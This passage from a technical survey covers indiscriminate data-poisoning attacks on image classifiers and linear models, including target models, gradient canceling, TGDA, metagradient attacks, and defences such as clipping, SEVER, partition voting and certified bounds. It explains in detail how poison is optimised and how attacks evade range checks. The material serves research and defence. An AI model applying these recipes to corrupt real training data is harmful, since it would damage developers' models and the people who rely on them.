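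Part of the answer is a trade-off. Lu and colleagues state that a larger corruption budget produces a more damaging target but also raises its reachability threshold. The toy dataset shows this with the hinge loss, $\lambda = 0.1$ and inputs between −1 and 1:

| Corruption budget | Target weight | Errors on clean points | Poison points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 91 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | All | 111 |
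| 2 | −1 | All | 123 |

Increasing the budget from 0.5 to 1.5 changes every prediction. Increasing it further to 2 only makes the wrong predictions more confident, and requires 12 more poison points. Parameter corruption maximises the loss, so it does not distinguish between these two changes.

For the MNIST logistic regression, a budget of 0.5 did too little damage to make a useful target, so Lu and colleagues used a budget of 1. The reported threshold for that target is 1.15. For the three-layer network, the reported threshold is 2.48, even though the target lowers accuracy by only about 20 points. The proven limits are about a quarter of these values, which is still far above a poison ratio of 0.03. For a given model, a more damaging target therefore needs more poison, but a target that does less damage to another model can need even more.

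Parameter corruption ignores how strongly the training data pulls on the corrupted weights, so the attacker learns the threshold only after choosing the target. Its budget limits how far the target can be from the clean model, but the halved MNIST target showed earlier that limiting this distance is a poor substitute for limiting the amount of poison.

### Targets that misclassify one image

A target that has to get only one test image wrong can stay much closer to the clean model. Xu and colleagues find such targets by taking one gradient step from the clean model, as described earlier, and call the smallest sufficient step size the poisoning distance. For the clean model $\theta_c$, a test image $x_t$ and a chosen wrong class $y_p$, it is

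$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, \theta_c - \eta g) = y_p\},\qquad g = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_c; x_t, y_p)$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction, and a binary search finds the step size. For binary logistic regression there is an exact formula. If the clean model classifies the image correctly with margin $t$, the distance is

$$\delta = \frac{t\,(1 + e^{-t})}{\|x_t\|^2}$$

The distance doesn't depend on the clean training data, so somebody who has a pretrained model but not its data can still calculate it. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how strongly the clean data would counteract the change, which is why Xu and colleagues also use the reachability threshold.

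They tested these measures against real attacks on ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The main attack, gradient matching, makes small changes to correctly labelled training images so that training on them pushes the model towards the wrong prediction. It altered 1% of the training set. They used the target weights only to predict the attack's success, not to guide it.

Success rates varied widely between images, which the averages did not show. Xu and colleagues tried to get each of 100 aeroplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations of image and class, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

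A simpler measure that needs no target model accounts for some of the variation. It is the share of epochs, over 100 clean training runs, in which the model classifies the image correctly. Among aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest share and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. But this measure is the same for every wrong class, while the attack's success on a single image depends heavily on which wrong class the attacker wants.

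Each wrong class has its own poisoning distance and threshold. For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest wrong class to induce with the easiest. Both measures should be higher for the harder class, and each was in eight of the ten cases. The exceptions were cats and horses for the distance, and dogs and horses for the threshold.

This is useful but imprecise. For aeroplanes, the average distance was 0.119 for the hardest wrong class and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030, so the values for individual images overlap heavily. Comparing only the hardest and easiest wrong classes is also easier than ranking all nine. In a further test on pairs of wrong classes for the same image, larger differences in distance generally went with larger differences in success.

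The average thresholds ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0034, all below the 1% of the data that the attack altered. They are consistent with the high success rates, but they are too low to rule out many attacks. They also show how much less poisoned data it takes to attack one image than to lower overall accuracy. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, a corrupted target that lowers overall accuracy by about 22 points has a proven limit of about 0.33, roughly a hundred times the highest of these averages.

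For ten images that the clean models nearly always classified correctly, raising the altered share of the training data from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the share of correct epochs no longer reliably predicted how hard an image was to attack. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts for the images with the highest share of correct epochs and 25% for those with the lowest, the opposite of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images.

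### Damage and cost in one problem

All these methods treat damage and cost separately to some extent. Label flipping looks for errors and keeps the clean loss low only as a rough way to limit the cost. Parameter corruption maximises the loss within a budget for weight changes, and the poisoning distance measures the smallest step of one particular kind. What an attacker would ideally solve is

$$\max_\theta\; H(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad m(\theta) \le \epsilon n$$

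where $H$ is the harm and $m(\theta)$ is the smallest number of admissible poison points that makes training produce $\theta$.

In a related problem, Lu and colleagues replace the single target with the set of all models that do the required damage. The attack succeeds if it can reach any model in the set. They also report a reviewer's objection that searching a very large set may take too much computation.

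The threshold formula can't simply replace $m(\theta)$ because it assumes unlimited inputs. Under that assumption, an attacker could satisfy any limit for a linear model without an intercept by shrinking the weights. With limited inputs, calculating $m(\theta)$ exactly requires checking every direction in which a rival model could fit the data better, which brings back a version of the two-level problem that choosing a target was supposed to avoid.

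Koh and colleagues came closest to considering both by running the attack on all 48 candidates and measuring the damage after retraining. This search accounts for what the poison can achieve, but it covers only models produced by label flipping. It was practical because each attack on a linear classifier took little computation. For a neural network, every candidate would require another round of optimising the poison and another full training run.

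## Poisoning neural networks by canceling gradients, 2022 to 2025

Most of the attacks in the previous sections were built for linear models, and they do little damage to neural networks. The online attack of Suya and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy on the targeted digit by less than 2%, even with a lot of poison. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) tested other attacks on the full MNIST dataset. At a poison ratio of 0.03, a modified min-max attack slightly improved a convolutional network's accuracy. The back-gradient attack, a form of gradient ascent designed for deep networks, took 2,153 hours to lower accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. It had looked stronger in earlier tests on 1,000 training images, but Lu, Kamath and Yu found that it weakens as the training set grows, even at a fixed poison ratio.

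Their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), also has no target model. It uses the same second-derivative formula as the influence attack to estimate how the trained weights respond to the poison. Between steps on the poison, the attacker trains the victim's model for 20 ordinary steps rather than to convergence. A second neural network generates the poison. It first learns to reproduce clean images, and the attacker then trains it to turn clean images and their labels into harmful altered images. One pass generates the whole poison set, so the running time doesn't depend on the number of poison points.

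At a poisoning ratio of 0.03, TGDA lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.1 points. On CIFAR-10 it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 points, in an attack that took 162 hours on eight GPUs. Flipping labels at the same ratio lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Lu, Kamath and Yu had hoped to lower accuracy by far more than the share of poison, as seems possible on simpler models.

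They also concluded that target models wouldn't work against neural networks. Attackers usually made targets by training on flipped labels, which do little harm to neural networks. Even at a ratio of 1, label flipping lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only about 0.1 points, so it couldn't produce a damaging target. A year later, the same three researchers got around this problem by using parameter corruption to make their targets.

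### Moving the poison until the gradients cancel

Lu and colleagues call the new attack gradient canceling. The attacker fixes the target model $\theta_p$ and calculates the average clean gradient $g_c$ there once. The poison set starts as $m$ randomly chosen clean training images. The attacker then changes their pixels, but not their labels, to minimise

$$\frac12\,\|r\|^2,\qquad r = g_c + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p;\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

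where $r$ is the gradient left over at the target. Each image moves a small step in the direction that shrinks $r$:

$$\tilde x_j \;\leftarrow\; \tilde x_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial \tilde x_j}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p;\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\right]^{\!\top} r$$

The step size is $\eta$. If the attacker must keep pixel values within limits, each step ends by moving the images back within them. Lu and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 passes. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation, and the attacker needs to train a model only at the end, to measure the damage.

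In the toy dataset, suppose the victim uses the logistic loss without a regulariser, inputs can have any size, and the target is $w = -0.5$. The attacker starts with 150 copies of a clean point with input 1 and label 1. Each copy has a gradient of −0.62, which pushes the weight away from the target. Gradient canceling lowers all 150 inputs together, past zero, until they reach about −1.15. Each copy then has a gradient of +0.415, and together the copies exactly cancel the clean data's gradient. The labels haven't changed, but the inputs now look like members of the other class. Lu and colleagues call such attacks "clean label", a term that fits only if the altered images still match their labels.

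Gradient canceling minimises the same quantity as the KKT attack, but works with any differentiable loss and any number of classes. It doesn't search over ways to split the poison between classes, because the poison keeps the labels of the starting images. Unlike the KKT attack, it isn't guaranteed to find the best points for a given split, because the problem is generally not convex in the pixels.

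The problem becomes convex if the attacker optimises a distribution over all possible images instead of a fixed list, because the average gradient is linear in the distribution. Lu and colleagues outline a method that uses this convexity. In each round, it adds the image that best counteracts the remaining gradient and reduces the weight of the earlier images. The method resembles the online attack but needs no retraining. However, finding the best image is still a non-convex problem for a neural network, and the attacker has to convert the weights into a whole number of copies of each image. In their experiments, they therefore adjusted a fixed number of images directly.

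### Accuracy lost at three poison ratios

The comparison covers TGDA and an indiscriminate version of gradient matching, the attack that Xu and colleagues used against single images. Gradient matching defines a reversed loss that rewards errors on clean data, then adjusts the poison to align its gradient with the gradient of that loss. It has no target model and matches only the gradient's direction, not its size.

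The table gives the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, after retraining from scratch. The second column gives the target model's drop. For the two MNIST networks, that column uses the accuracies given earlier rather than the paper's slightly lower figures.

| Data and model | Target | Canceling, 0.03 | Canceling, 0.1 | Canceling, 1 | TGDA, 0.03 | TGDA, 1 | Matching, 0.03 | Matching, 1 |
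|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 12.1 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 21.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 25.9 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 5.5 | 17.2 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 10.9 |

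Gradient canceling lowers accuracy the most in every row, and its advantage is largest when there is little poison. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning ratio of 0.03, it lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by more than twice as much as TGDA does. The gap is similar at 0.1, where TGDA lowers accuracy by 6.3 points and gradient matching by 7.6. At a ratio of 1, TGDA lowers it by nearly as much as gradient canceling.

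One reason may be that the target limits how much damage gradient canceling can do. The CIFAR-10 target loses 21.7 points, so an attacker who gets closer to it can't expect to do much more damage than that, while TGDA has no such limit. An attacker with enough poison for a ratio of 1 might do better with a target that loses more points.

Letting the attacker replace clean images, instead of only adding poison, made little difference. On MNIST at a ratio of 0.03, it raised the losses by at most 0.25 points, although the attacker removed clean images at random rather than choosing the most useful ones.

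All the attacks in the comparison used the same random seed for retraining, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The gaps at a ratio of 0.03 are probably too large for this to matter, but the gap of about one point on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 1 could be noise.

### Damage far below the threshold

According to the reachability theorem, training can't exactly reproduce a target model if the poison ratio is below the target's threshold. Most of these attacks used ratios well below it and still did a lot of damage. The CIFAR-10 target has a reported threshold of 1.29 and a proven limit of about 0.33. At a ratio of 0.03, less than a tenth of the proven limit, the poisoned model lost 63% as much accuracy as its target. On MNIST, logistic regression lost 90% as much accuracy as its target at a ratio of 0.1, about a third of the proven limit.

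As on the toy dataset, a model can make the same errors as the target model without having its exact weights. Reaching a weight of −0.5 takes at least 112 poison points, even when their size is unlimited. With 100, gradient canceling moves every poison input to about −2.56 and stops before it has canceled the whole gradient. Training on the resulting data gives a model with a weight of about −0.45, which still misclassifies every clean point.

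The threshold is therefore a poor guide for choosing targets. Lu and colleagues recommend preparing several targets with different amounts of corruption and discarding those whose threshold is above the available poison ratio. An attacker with a ratio of 0.03 who followed this advice would have discarded every target in the table, including the one that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points. Halving the target weights also strengthened the attack on networks trained on MNIST. At a ratio of 0.03, the accuracy loss rose from 6.1 to 9.3 points for the three-layer network and from 9.6 to 12.0 for the convolutional one, though that ratio is far below the new reported thresholds of 1.41 and 0.42.

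Accuracy also does not change abruptly at the threshold in these experiments, although it did on the small OR dataset. When Lu and colleagues set the ratio equal to the reported threshold, ResNet-18 lost 20.0 points of accuracy, compared with 18.3 at a ratio of 1. The convolutional network on MNIST lost 23.8 points in both cases.

### Which threshold the experiments support

The leftover gradient is the main evidence for reporting two-class thresholds rather than the lower proven limits. Lu and colleagues fixed the ratio at 1 on MNIST and attacked targets with different thresholds. When the two-class threshold was above 1, the leftover gradient leveled off above zero, and it stayed higher for targets with higher thresholds. But this shows only that gradient canceling failed to reach these targets, and another attack might have succeeded.

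Another of their experiments suggests that this can happen. They took the logistic regression that TGDA had produced on MNIST at a ratio of 1 and used it as a target. Its two-class threshold is 2.33, and if that were a real limit, TGDA couldn't have produced the model at a ratio of 1. The proven limit for ten classes is about 0.59, which is consistent with TGDA's ratio. This reasoning assumes that training had brought the gradient close to zero, as it should for a convex model that trains for long enough.

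At the same ratio of 1, the logistic regression lost only 5.5 points under gradient canceling, compared with 9.0 under TGDA. The poison TGDA had found would have been a nearly perfect solution, but gradient canceling didn't find it or anything equally good. Gradient canceling came closer to TGDA on the two neural networks, which lost 5.0 and 4.7 points, compared with 5.5 and 4.8 under TGDA. At least for logistic regression, the two-class threshold therefore seems to reflect how well this search works rather than what is possible.

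The proven limit may be too low to be a good estimate either. On TinyImageNet it is about 0.096, which doesn't rule out reaching the target at a ratio of 0.1, but the attack caused only two-thirds of the target's damage at that ratio. The search may have failed again, or the real minimum may be higher than the proven limit, because the proof uses only one number computed from the last layer's gradient. The amount of poison these targets require is unknown.

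### Clipping, filters and voting

In the MNIST experiments above, the attacker could use pixel values outside the range of real images. A program that reads ordinary image files would never receive such values, and a simple range check would catch them. Lu and colleagues repeated the MNIST attacks with the poison clipped to the range of the clean data. They also tested SEVER, the filter that removes points with unusual gradients, set to remove as many points as the attacker had added. The table shows accuracy losses in percentage points at a ratio of 0.03.

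| MNIST model | No limits | Clipped | No limits, then SEVER | Clipped, then SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.8 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| Three-layer network | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Clipping removes 39% to 51% of the damage at this ratio, and adding more poison doesn't fully make up for it. The convolutional network loses 13.3 points to the clipped attack at a ratio of 1, less than the 20.1 points it loses to the unlimited attack at a ratio of 0.1. Even so, the clipped attack does two to five times as much damage as TGDA at a ratio of 0.03.

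These tests cover only MNIST, so they don't show how much of the 13.7-point loss on CIFAR-10 would remain after clipping. Large pixel values might also disrupt training regardless of the target. A control attack with equally large random values would separate the two effects.

SEVER removes much less of the clipped poison's damage than of the unlimited poison's. But even after SEVER, the unlimited attack does more harm than the clipped one, so an attacker would gain from clipping only if the victim also checks pixel ranges. SEVER also becomes less effective as the dose grows. At a ratio of 1, it reduces the unlimited attack's damage to the convolutional network only from 23.8 to 21.1 points. A real defender wouldn't know how many data points to remove, which could make the filter even less effective. Two other defences, removing the most influential data points and training on randomly altered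 copies of the data, each recovered less than one point in every test.

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) divides the training data into many separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote of their predictions, so each poison point can affect only one vote. It doesn't try to find the poison. Lu and colleagues tested it at a ratio of 0.008, using 1,200 or 3,000 parts. The table gives the results for 1,200.

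| MNIST model | Loss from the attack, no defence | Loss from DPA, no attack | Further loss when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Three-layer network | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Convolutional network | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

DPA reduces the attack's effect on all three models, but its models are less accurate even without an attack because each trains on so few images. For the two networks, this loss alone is greater than the damage from the attack. Only the logistic regression is more accurate under attack with DPA than without it. DPA also provides a guarantee against other attacks of the same size, which may justify the lost accuracy.

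### Frozen feature extractors

Many developers now download a feature extractor, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers called features, and train only a linear classifier on its output. An attacker is then poisoning a linear model, the setting where the theory is strongest, but has to supply images rather than features.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked two such systems on CIFAR-10. Both extractors were trained without labels, one on CIFAR-10 itself and the other on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They assumed that the extractor was trustworthy and fixed, and created a target by corrupting only the linear classifier's weights.

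When the attacker can insert features directly, gradient canceling works almost perfectly. At a poisoning ratio of 0.03, it lowered the first system's accuracy by 36.6 points, about the same as the targeted drop, using features only slightly larger than normal. The hard part was finding pictures that produce these features.

The table shows the accuracy losses at a ratio of 0.03. "Limited" means that the attack clips the pixels and also penalises changes to the original image.

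| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling on features | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Gradient canceling on pixels, no limits | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient canceling on pixels, limited | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| TGDA on pixels, limited | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Feature matching, strongest penalty | 6.3 | 21.5 |

Without limits, the poison images look like noise, and their values are about 100 times larger than normal for the first extractor and 290 times for the second. With limits, gradient canceling loses about 90% of its effect and is hardly better than TGDA. In the earlier MNIST experiments, where the victim trained the whole model, clipping alone removed only about half of the damage. The comparison isn't exact, because the data differ and the later attack also had to keep the images similar to the originals.

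Feature matching splits the problem into stages. The attacker first uses gradient canceling to find harmful features $\zeta$, then looks for an image $\nu$ that produces each one while staying close to a clean image $\mu'$:

$$\min_\nu\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|f(\nu)-\zeta\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\nu-\mu'\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the extractor, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing the clean image. For each harmful feature vector, the search starts from the training image whose features are closest to that vector.

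The strongest penalty that Lu and colleagues tried, $\beta = 0.25$, kept the poison for the first extractor within the normal range of pixel values and caused a 6.3-point drop. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 increased the drop to 14.4 points, but the pixel values became 5.5 times larger than normal and the noise was easy to see.

Most of the 21.5-point loss for the ImageNet extractor came from the roughly 12% of poison images that had abnormally large values. Removing them reduced the loss to 7.2 points. With a weaker penalty, removing 18% of the images reduced the loss from 33.5 to 6.7 points. At this ratio, poison that passes a simple range check causes a loss of about 6 or 7 points in either system.

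Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels. The gradient of a poison point depends on its label as well as its features, and gradient canceling optimizes the features for a particular label. Feature matching then assigns each poison image the label of the clean image it started from. If the two labels differ, the gradients no longer cancel, even if the image reproduces the features exactly.

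### Removing the poison after training

A defender may discover the poison only after training a model on it. The reliable solution is to retrain without those points, but this takes a lot of computation for a large network. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen training points with much less. Researchers first developed them to comply with requests to delete personal data.

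*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practical unlearning methods for deep networks remove the effects of poison. Poison makes a good test because its harm can be measured and should disappear if the poisoned points are successfully unlearned. The methods failed against several types of poisoning, including indiscriminate attacks, although Pawelczyk and colleagues note that earlier evaluations had found them effective in a number of settings.

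The result is discouraging because unlearning, unlike filtering, doesn't have to find the poison first. Pawelczyk and colleagues see some signs that unlearning could become an efficient way to remove poison, but conclude that current methods "provide limited benefit over retraining".

For a linear model with a convex loss, the defender has the simpler option of removing the poison and continuing to train on the clean data. The clean gradient isn't zero at a target that needs poison, so this training moves the weights back to the clean model. This may not work for a neural network, because further training can settle in a different minimum that keeps some of the damage.

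### Differentiating through the whole training run

Target models became popular partly because solving the attacker's two-level problem directly took too much computation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made the direct approach much more practical for neural networks. A metagradient measures how a result of training, such as the final model's loss on test data, changes when some part of the training setup changes slightly. An attacker can compute the metagradient for the pixels of the poison images and follow it to increase the test loss, without choosing a target model.

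Training is a sequence of small updates, so the chain rule can carry the gradient back from the final model, through every update, to the data. This requires the model's state at each step, and storing all the states takes too much memory. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training in exactly the same order. With $T$ training steps and a chosen $k$, it stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and takes about as much computation as $1+\log_k T$ training runs. For 1,000 steps and $k = 10$, that means about 30 stored states and the computation of about four runs.

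The result is exact for the training run that took place, even if training stopped early. The influence attack instead relies on a formula that is accurate only near a minimum, and gradient canceling searches for poison that would make the target a point where training stops.

However, Engstrom and colleagues found that exact metagradients were often infinite for standard training routines, and that the final result could change too abruptly for small steps to help. They therefore modified the training routine to make the result vary more smoothly. Developers improving their own models can easily do this, but an attacker usually can't choose how the victim trains.

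On CIFAR-10, their metagradient descent attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%. They report that the best previous attack, gradient canceling, lowered it only to 91%, and so claim an order-of-magnitude improvement. The size of that improvement depends heavily on the baseline. In its original experiments, gradient canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the same dataset by 13.7 points at a poisoning ratio of 0.03, nearly as much as the 14 points for metagradient descent.

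The victim models differed, with a clean accuracy of 95% in the earlier experiments and 92% in the later ones. Different limits on pixel values could also explain much of the discrepancy, because gradient canceling lost most of its effect on frozen extractors when it had to produce normal-looking images. If so, the direct attack's main advantage is that it still works under realistic input limits, where gradient canceling mostly fails to get near its target.

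## Limits that hold for every target, 2023 to 2026

A limit on the damage from any poison set rules out many target models at once, whereas the reachability threshold rules them out one at a time. If no attack at a given ratio can raise the error above 5%, every target with a higher error is out of reach at that ratio. The 2017 damage certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues gave such a limit for linear models. Later work examines why some datasets have a low limit and extends certificates to neural networks.

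### Why some datasets are hard to poison

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the influence, KKT, min-max and online attacks on linear classifiers at a poison ratio of 0.03, with no filter. The attacks usually did similar damage to a given dataset, but the damage varied more than tenfold between datasets. The experiments left open whether the least damaged datasets would resist every attack or only the existing ones.

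Suya and colleagues first solved a simple case exactly. It has two equally common classes, whose inputs follow bell curves on a line with the same spread $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart. The victim uses the hinge loss, with a weight of either 1 or −1 and a free intercept. The attacker knows the clean distribution and can use any input between $-u$ and $u$.

The best attack puts all its poison at the two ends of this range, with the wrong labels. If the range is wide enough, the weight changes sign and the error becomes 1 minus the clean error. Otherwise the decision boundary moves by some distance $s$, and the error is

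$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2s-\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2s-\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With means of −1 and 1 and a spread of 0.5, the clean error is 2.28%. At a poison ratio of 0.03, the best attack with small inputs raises the error only to 2.31%. If the attacker can use inputs of about 59, the same amount of poison flips the sign of the weight and the error rises to 97.7%. Doubling the distance between the means raises the input size needed for this flip to about 99, while doubling the spread lowers it to about 53.

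Restricting the weight to 1 or −1 makes the classifier look safer than an ordinary one. On the toy dataset, with the hinge loss and no regulariser, three mislabelled points can flip the restricted weight only if their inputs exceed about 66. Inputs of 34 are enough to flip an ordinary weight, because it can shrink through zero. Suya and colleagues left the general case to future work.

### A bound for any linear classifier

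For data with many features, the same three factors can be measured on the clean model's scores, $\theta_c^\top x$. The separation, Sep, is the distance between the two classes' average scores. The spread, SD, is the square root of the variance within the classes, averaged over both. The size of the admissible set is the range of scores that it allows:

$$\text{Size} = \max_{x\in\mathcal F}\theta_c^\top x - \min_{x\in\mathcal F}\theta_c^\top x$$

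For the hinge loss, the highest error that any attack can cause then satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \bar L(\theta_c; D_c) + \epsilon\,(1+\text{Size})$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poison ratio and $\bar L$ the average loss. As in the 2017 certificate, the combined loss on the clean and poison points limits the damage, here because every error costs a hinge loss of at least 1. The clean model's combined loss can't be lower than the induced model's. Finally, if the clean model's boundary crosses the admissible set, no poison point can have a loss above 1 + Size under the clean model. Well-separated classes with little spread keep the first term small, and a small admissible set limits the second.

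The bound is loose. On the toy dataset, with inputs between −1 and 1, it allows an error of 9% at a ratio of 0.03, although no attack causes any error until the ratio passes 1. The 2017 certificate gives 6% at that ratio, and it can't be looser than the new bound because it uses the actual worst loss on an admissible point and searches over all models.

The factors are more useful for explaining differences between datasets. The table gives results for SVMs at a ratio of 0.03, under the most damaging of the four attacks. It shows ratios of the factors because scaling all the weights doesn't change these ratios. Filtered Enron is the spam dataset without the 3% of points closest to the clean boundary.

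| Dataset | Clean error | Increase under attack | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error is a poor predictor of vulnerability. Adult has the highest clean error but is hard to poison, while filtered Enron has the lowest and is the easiest to poison. Both ratios separate the three hardest datasets from the rest, but they don't rank datasets reliably within each group. This evidence is limited because it covers only seven datasets, three of them from MNIST and two from Enron. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, and say that the factors can't predict how much damage an optimal attack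 would do.

The bound is far above the measured errors. If the clean SVM gives each MNIST 1–7 class an average margin of at least 1, the ratio of 0.23 implies a bound of at least 29%, while the strongest attack reached 3.6% error. For Enron, the same calculation gives a bound well above 100%.

A filter can shrink the admissible set. On Enron, discarding points too far from their class centres raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, but the best attack still increased the error by 25.6 points. MNIST 4–9 has a similar ratio of 0.14 without a filter, and its error rose by only 6.6 points. The size of the admissible set therefore explains only part of the difference between the two datasets.

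Better features reduced the damage from poisoning more consistently. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate trucks from ships, using features from several neural networks. Deeper networks and longer pretraining raised both ratios and reduced the damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error.

A low limit on overall error gives small groups little protection, because a 5% limit still allows a model to get every record wrong in a group that makes up 5% of the data. The Adult dataset is hard to poison when damage is measured by overall error, yet the online attack severely reduced accuracy on one cluster of its records at almost the same poison ratio.

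### Enclosing every model that training could produce

The bounds above assume that training finds the lowest loss, so they don't apply to neural networks. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) analyze the training run itself in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every weight. These limits form a box that contains every model the run could produce under a given poisoning budget.

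The method covers attackers who can change up to $n$ training points by limited amounts, in the features, the labels or both, and attackers who can replace up to $n$ points with anything. Both kinds know everything about the training run but cannot change the starting weights or the order of the data, and the certificate holds only for that start and order. If the attacker can replace points, the victim must clip gradients, which means limiting every entry of each point's gradient to a fixed range, because otherwise a single point could move the weights arbitrarily far.

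The calculation runs alongside ordinary training:

1. The box starts as a single point, the initial weights.
2. For each training point in the next batch, interval arithmetic, which works with ranges instead of single numbers, gives the lowest and highest gradient possible for any weights in the box and any permitted change to the point.
3. For each weight separately, the method assumes that the attacker uses the $n$ points that can shift the batch gradient the most. This gives a lowest gradient $g_L$ and a highest gradient $g_U$ for the batch.
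4. Both ends of the box take a training step with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\, g_U,\qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\, g_L$$

After the last step, the same arithmetic gives a range for each class's score on a test input. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no permitted poison can change the prediction.

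The toy dataset shows how the box grows. Suppose the attacker can replace ten of the 100 points, with inputs between −1 and 1. The victim starts from $w = 0$ and trains on the whole dataset at each step, using the hinge loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and no regulariser. While $w$ is below 1, it rises by 0.1 per step without poison and by 0.08 if all ten replaced points push against it. After ten steps the box runs from 0.8 to 1, and training can reach both ends.

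From then on, the box includes the corner of the hinge loss, where the clean points' gradients drop to zero. The method lowers the bottom of the box as if no clean point contributed a gradient, which is true only at the top, and raises the top as if all of them did, which is true only lower down.

| Training steps | Lower limit on $w$ | Upper limit on $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 5 |
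| 100 | −0.1 | 10 |
| 150 | −0.6 | 15 |

Once the weight reaches 1, no choice of ten replacements can push it below 0.99. The model is never at risk, but after 100 steps the box includes negative weights, so the certificate fails.

After 50 steps, a target of $w = -0.5$ is outside the box, which proves that this attacker can't reach it. After 150 steps, the target is inside the box but still unreachable. An enclosure can therefore prove that a target is unreachable, but not that it is reachable.

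Even the tightest possible box can contain unreachable targets. For example, if two features are always equal and their weights start out equal, the weights stay equal throughout training. Only models on the diagonal of the box are then reachable, but the box also contains models with unequal weights. Proving that a target is reachable requires finding poison that produces it or calculating the reachable set exactly.

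### How tight the boxes are

When a model has many weights, step 3 loosens the box in another way. The points that shift one weight the most are rarely the ones that shift another the most, so the box includes combinations of weights that no real attack could produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes enclosures of other shapes that can record how weights move together. These are tighter but require much more computation.

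The original method often needs large batches or few passes through the data to give a useful guarantee. For MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues considered only flipped labels, reduced each image to 32 features, and trained for just three gradient steps, each on all 60,000 images. Deep Partition Aggregation, with 3,000 separate models, still certified at least as much accuracy for every number of flips.

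They also certified part of a larger, though still small, image network with two convolutional layers. They pretrained it on retinal scans and then retrained only its final dense layers on data that included a new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the pretrained network until the attacker could flip about 600 labels in each batch of 6,000, or 10%. An attacker who knew the data order could put all the poison into one batch, so the guarantee covers only about 600 changes across the whole dataset, or about 0.6% of its 97,477 images.

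The largest network they tested predicts steering angles for self-driving cars. They again retrained only the dense layers, and the attacker could change only the labels, and only by small amounts. Across the four datasets, each training step took 1.3 to 9.6 times as long with the certificate as without it.

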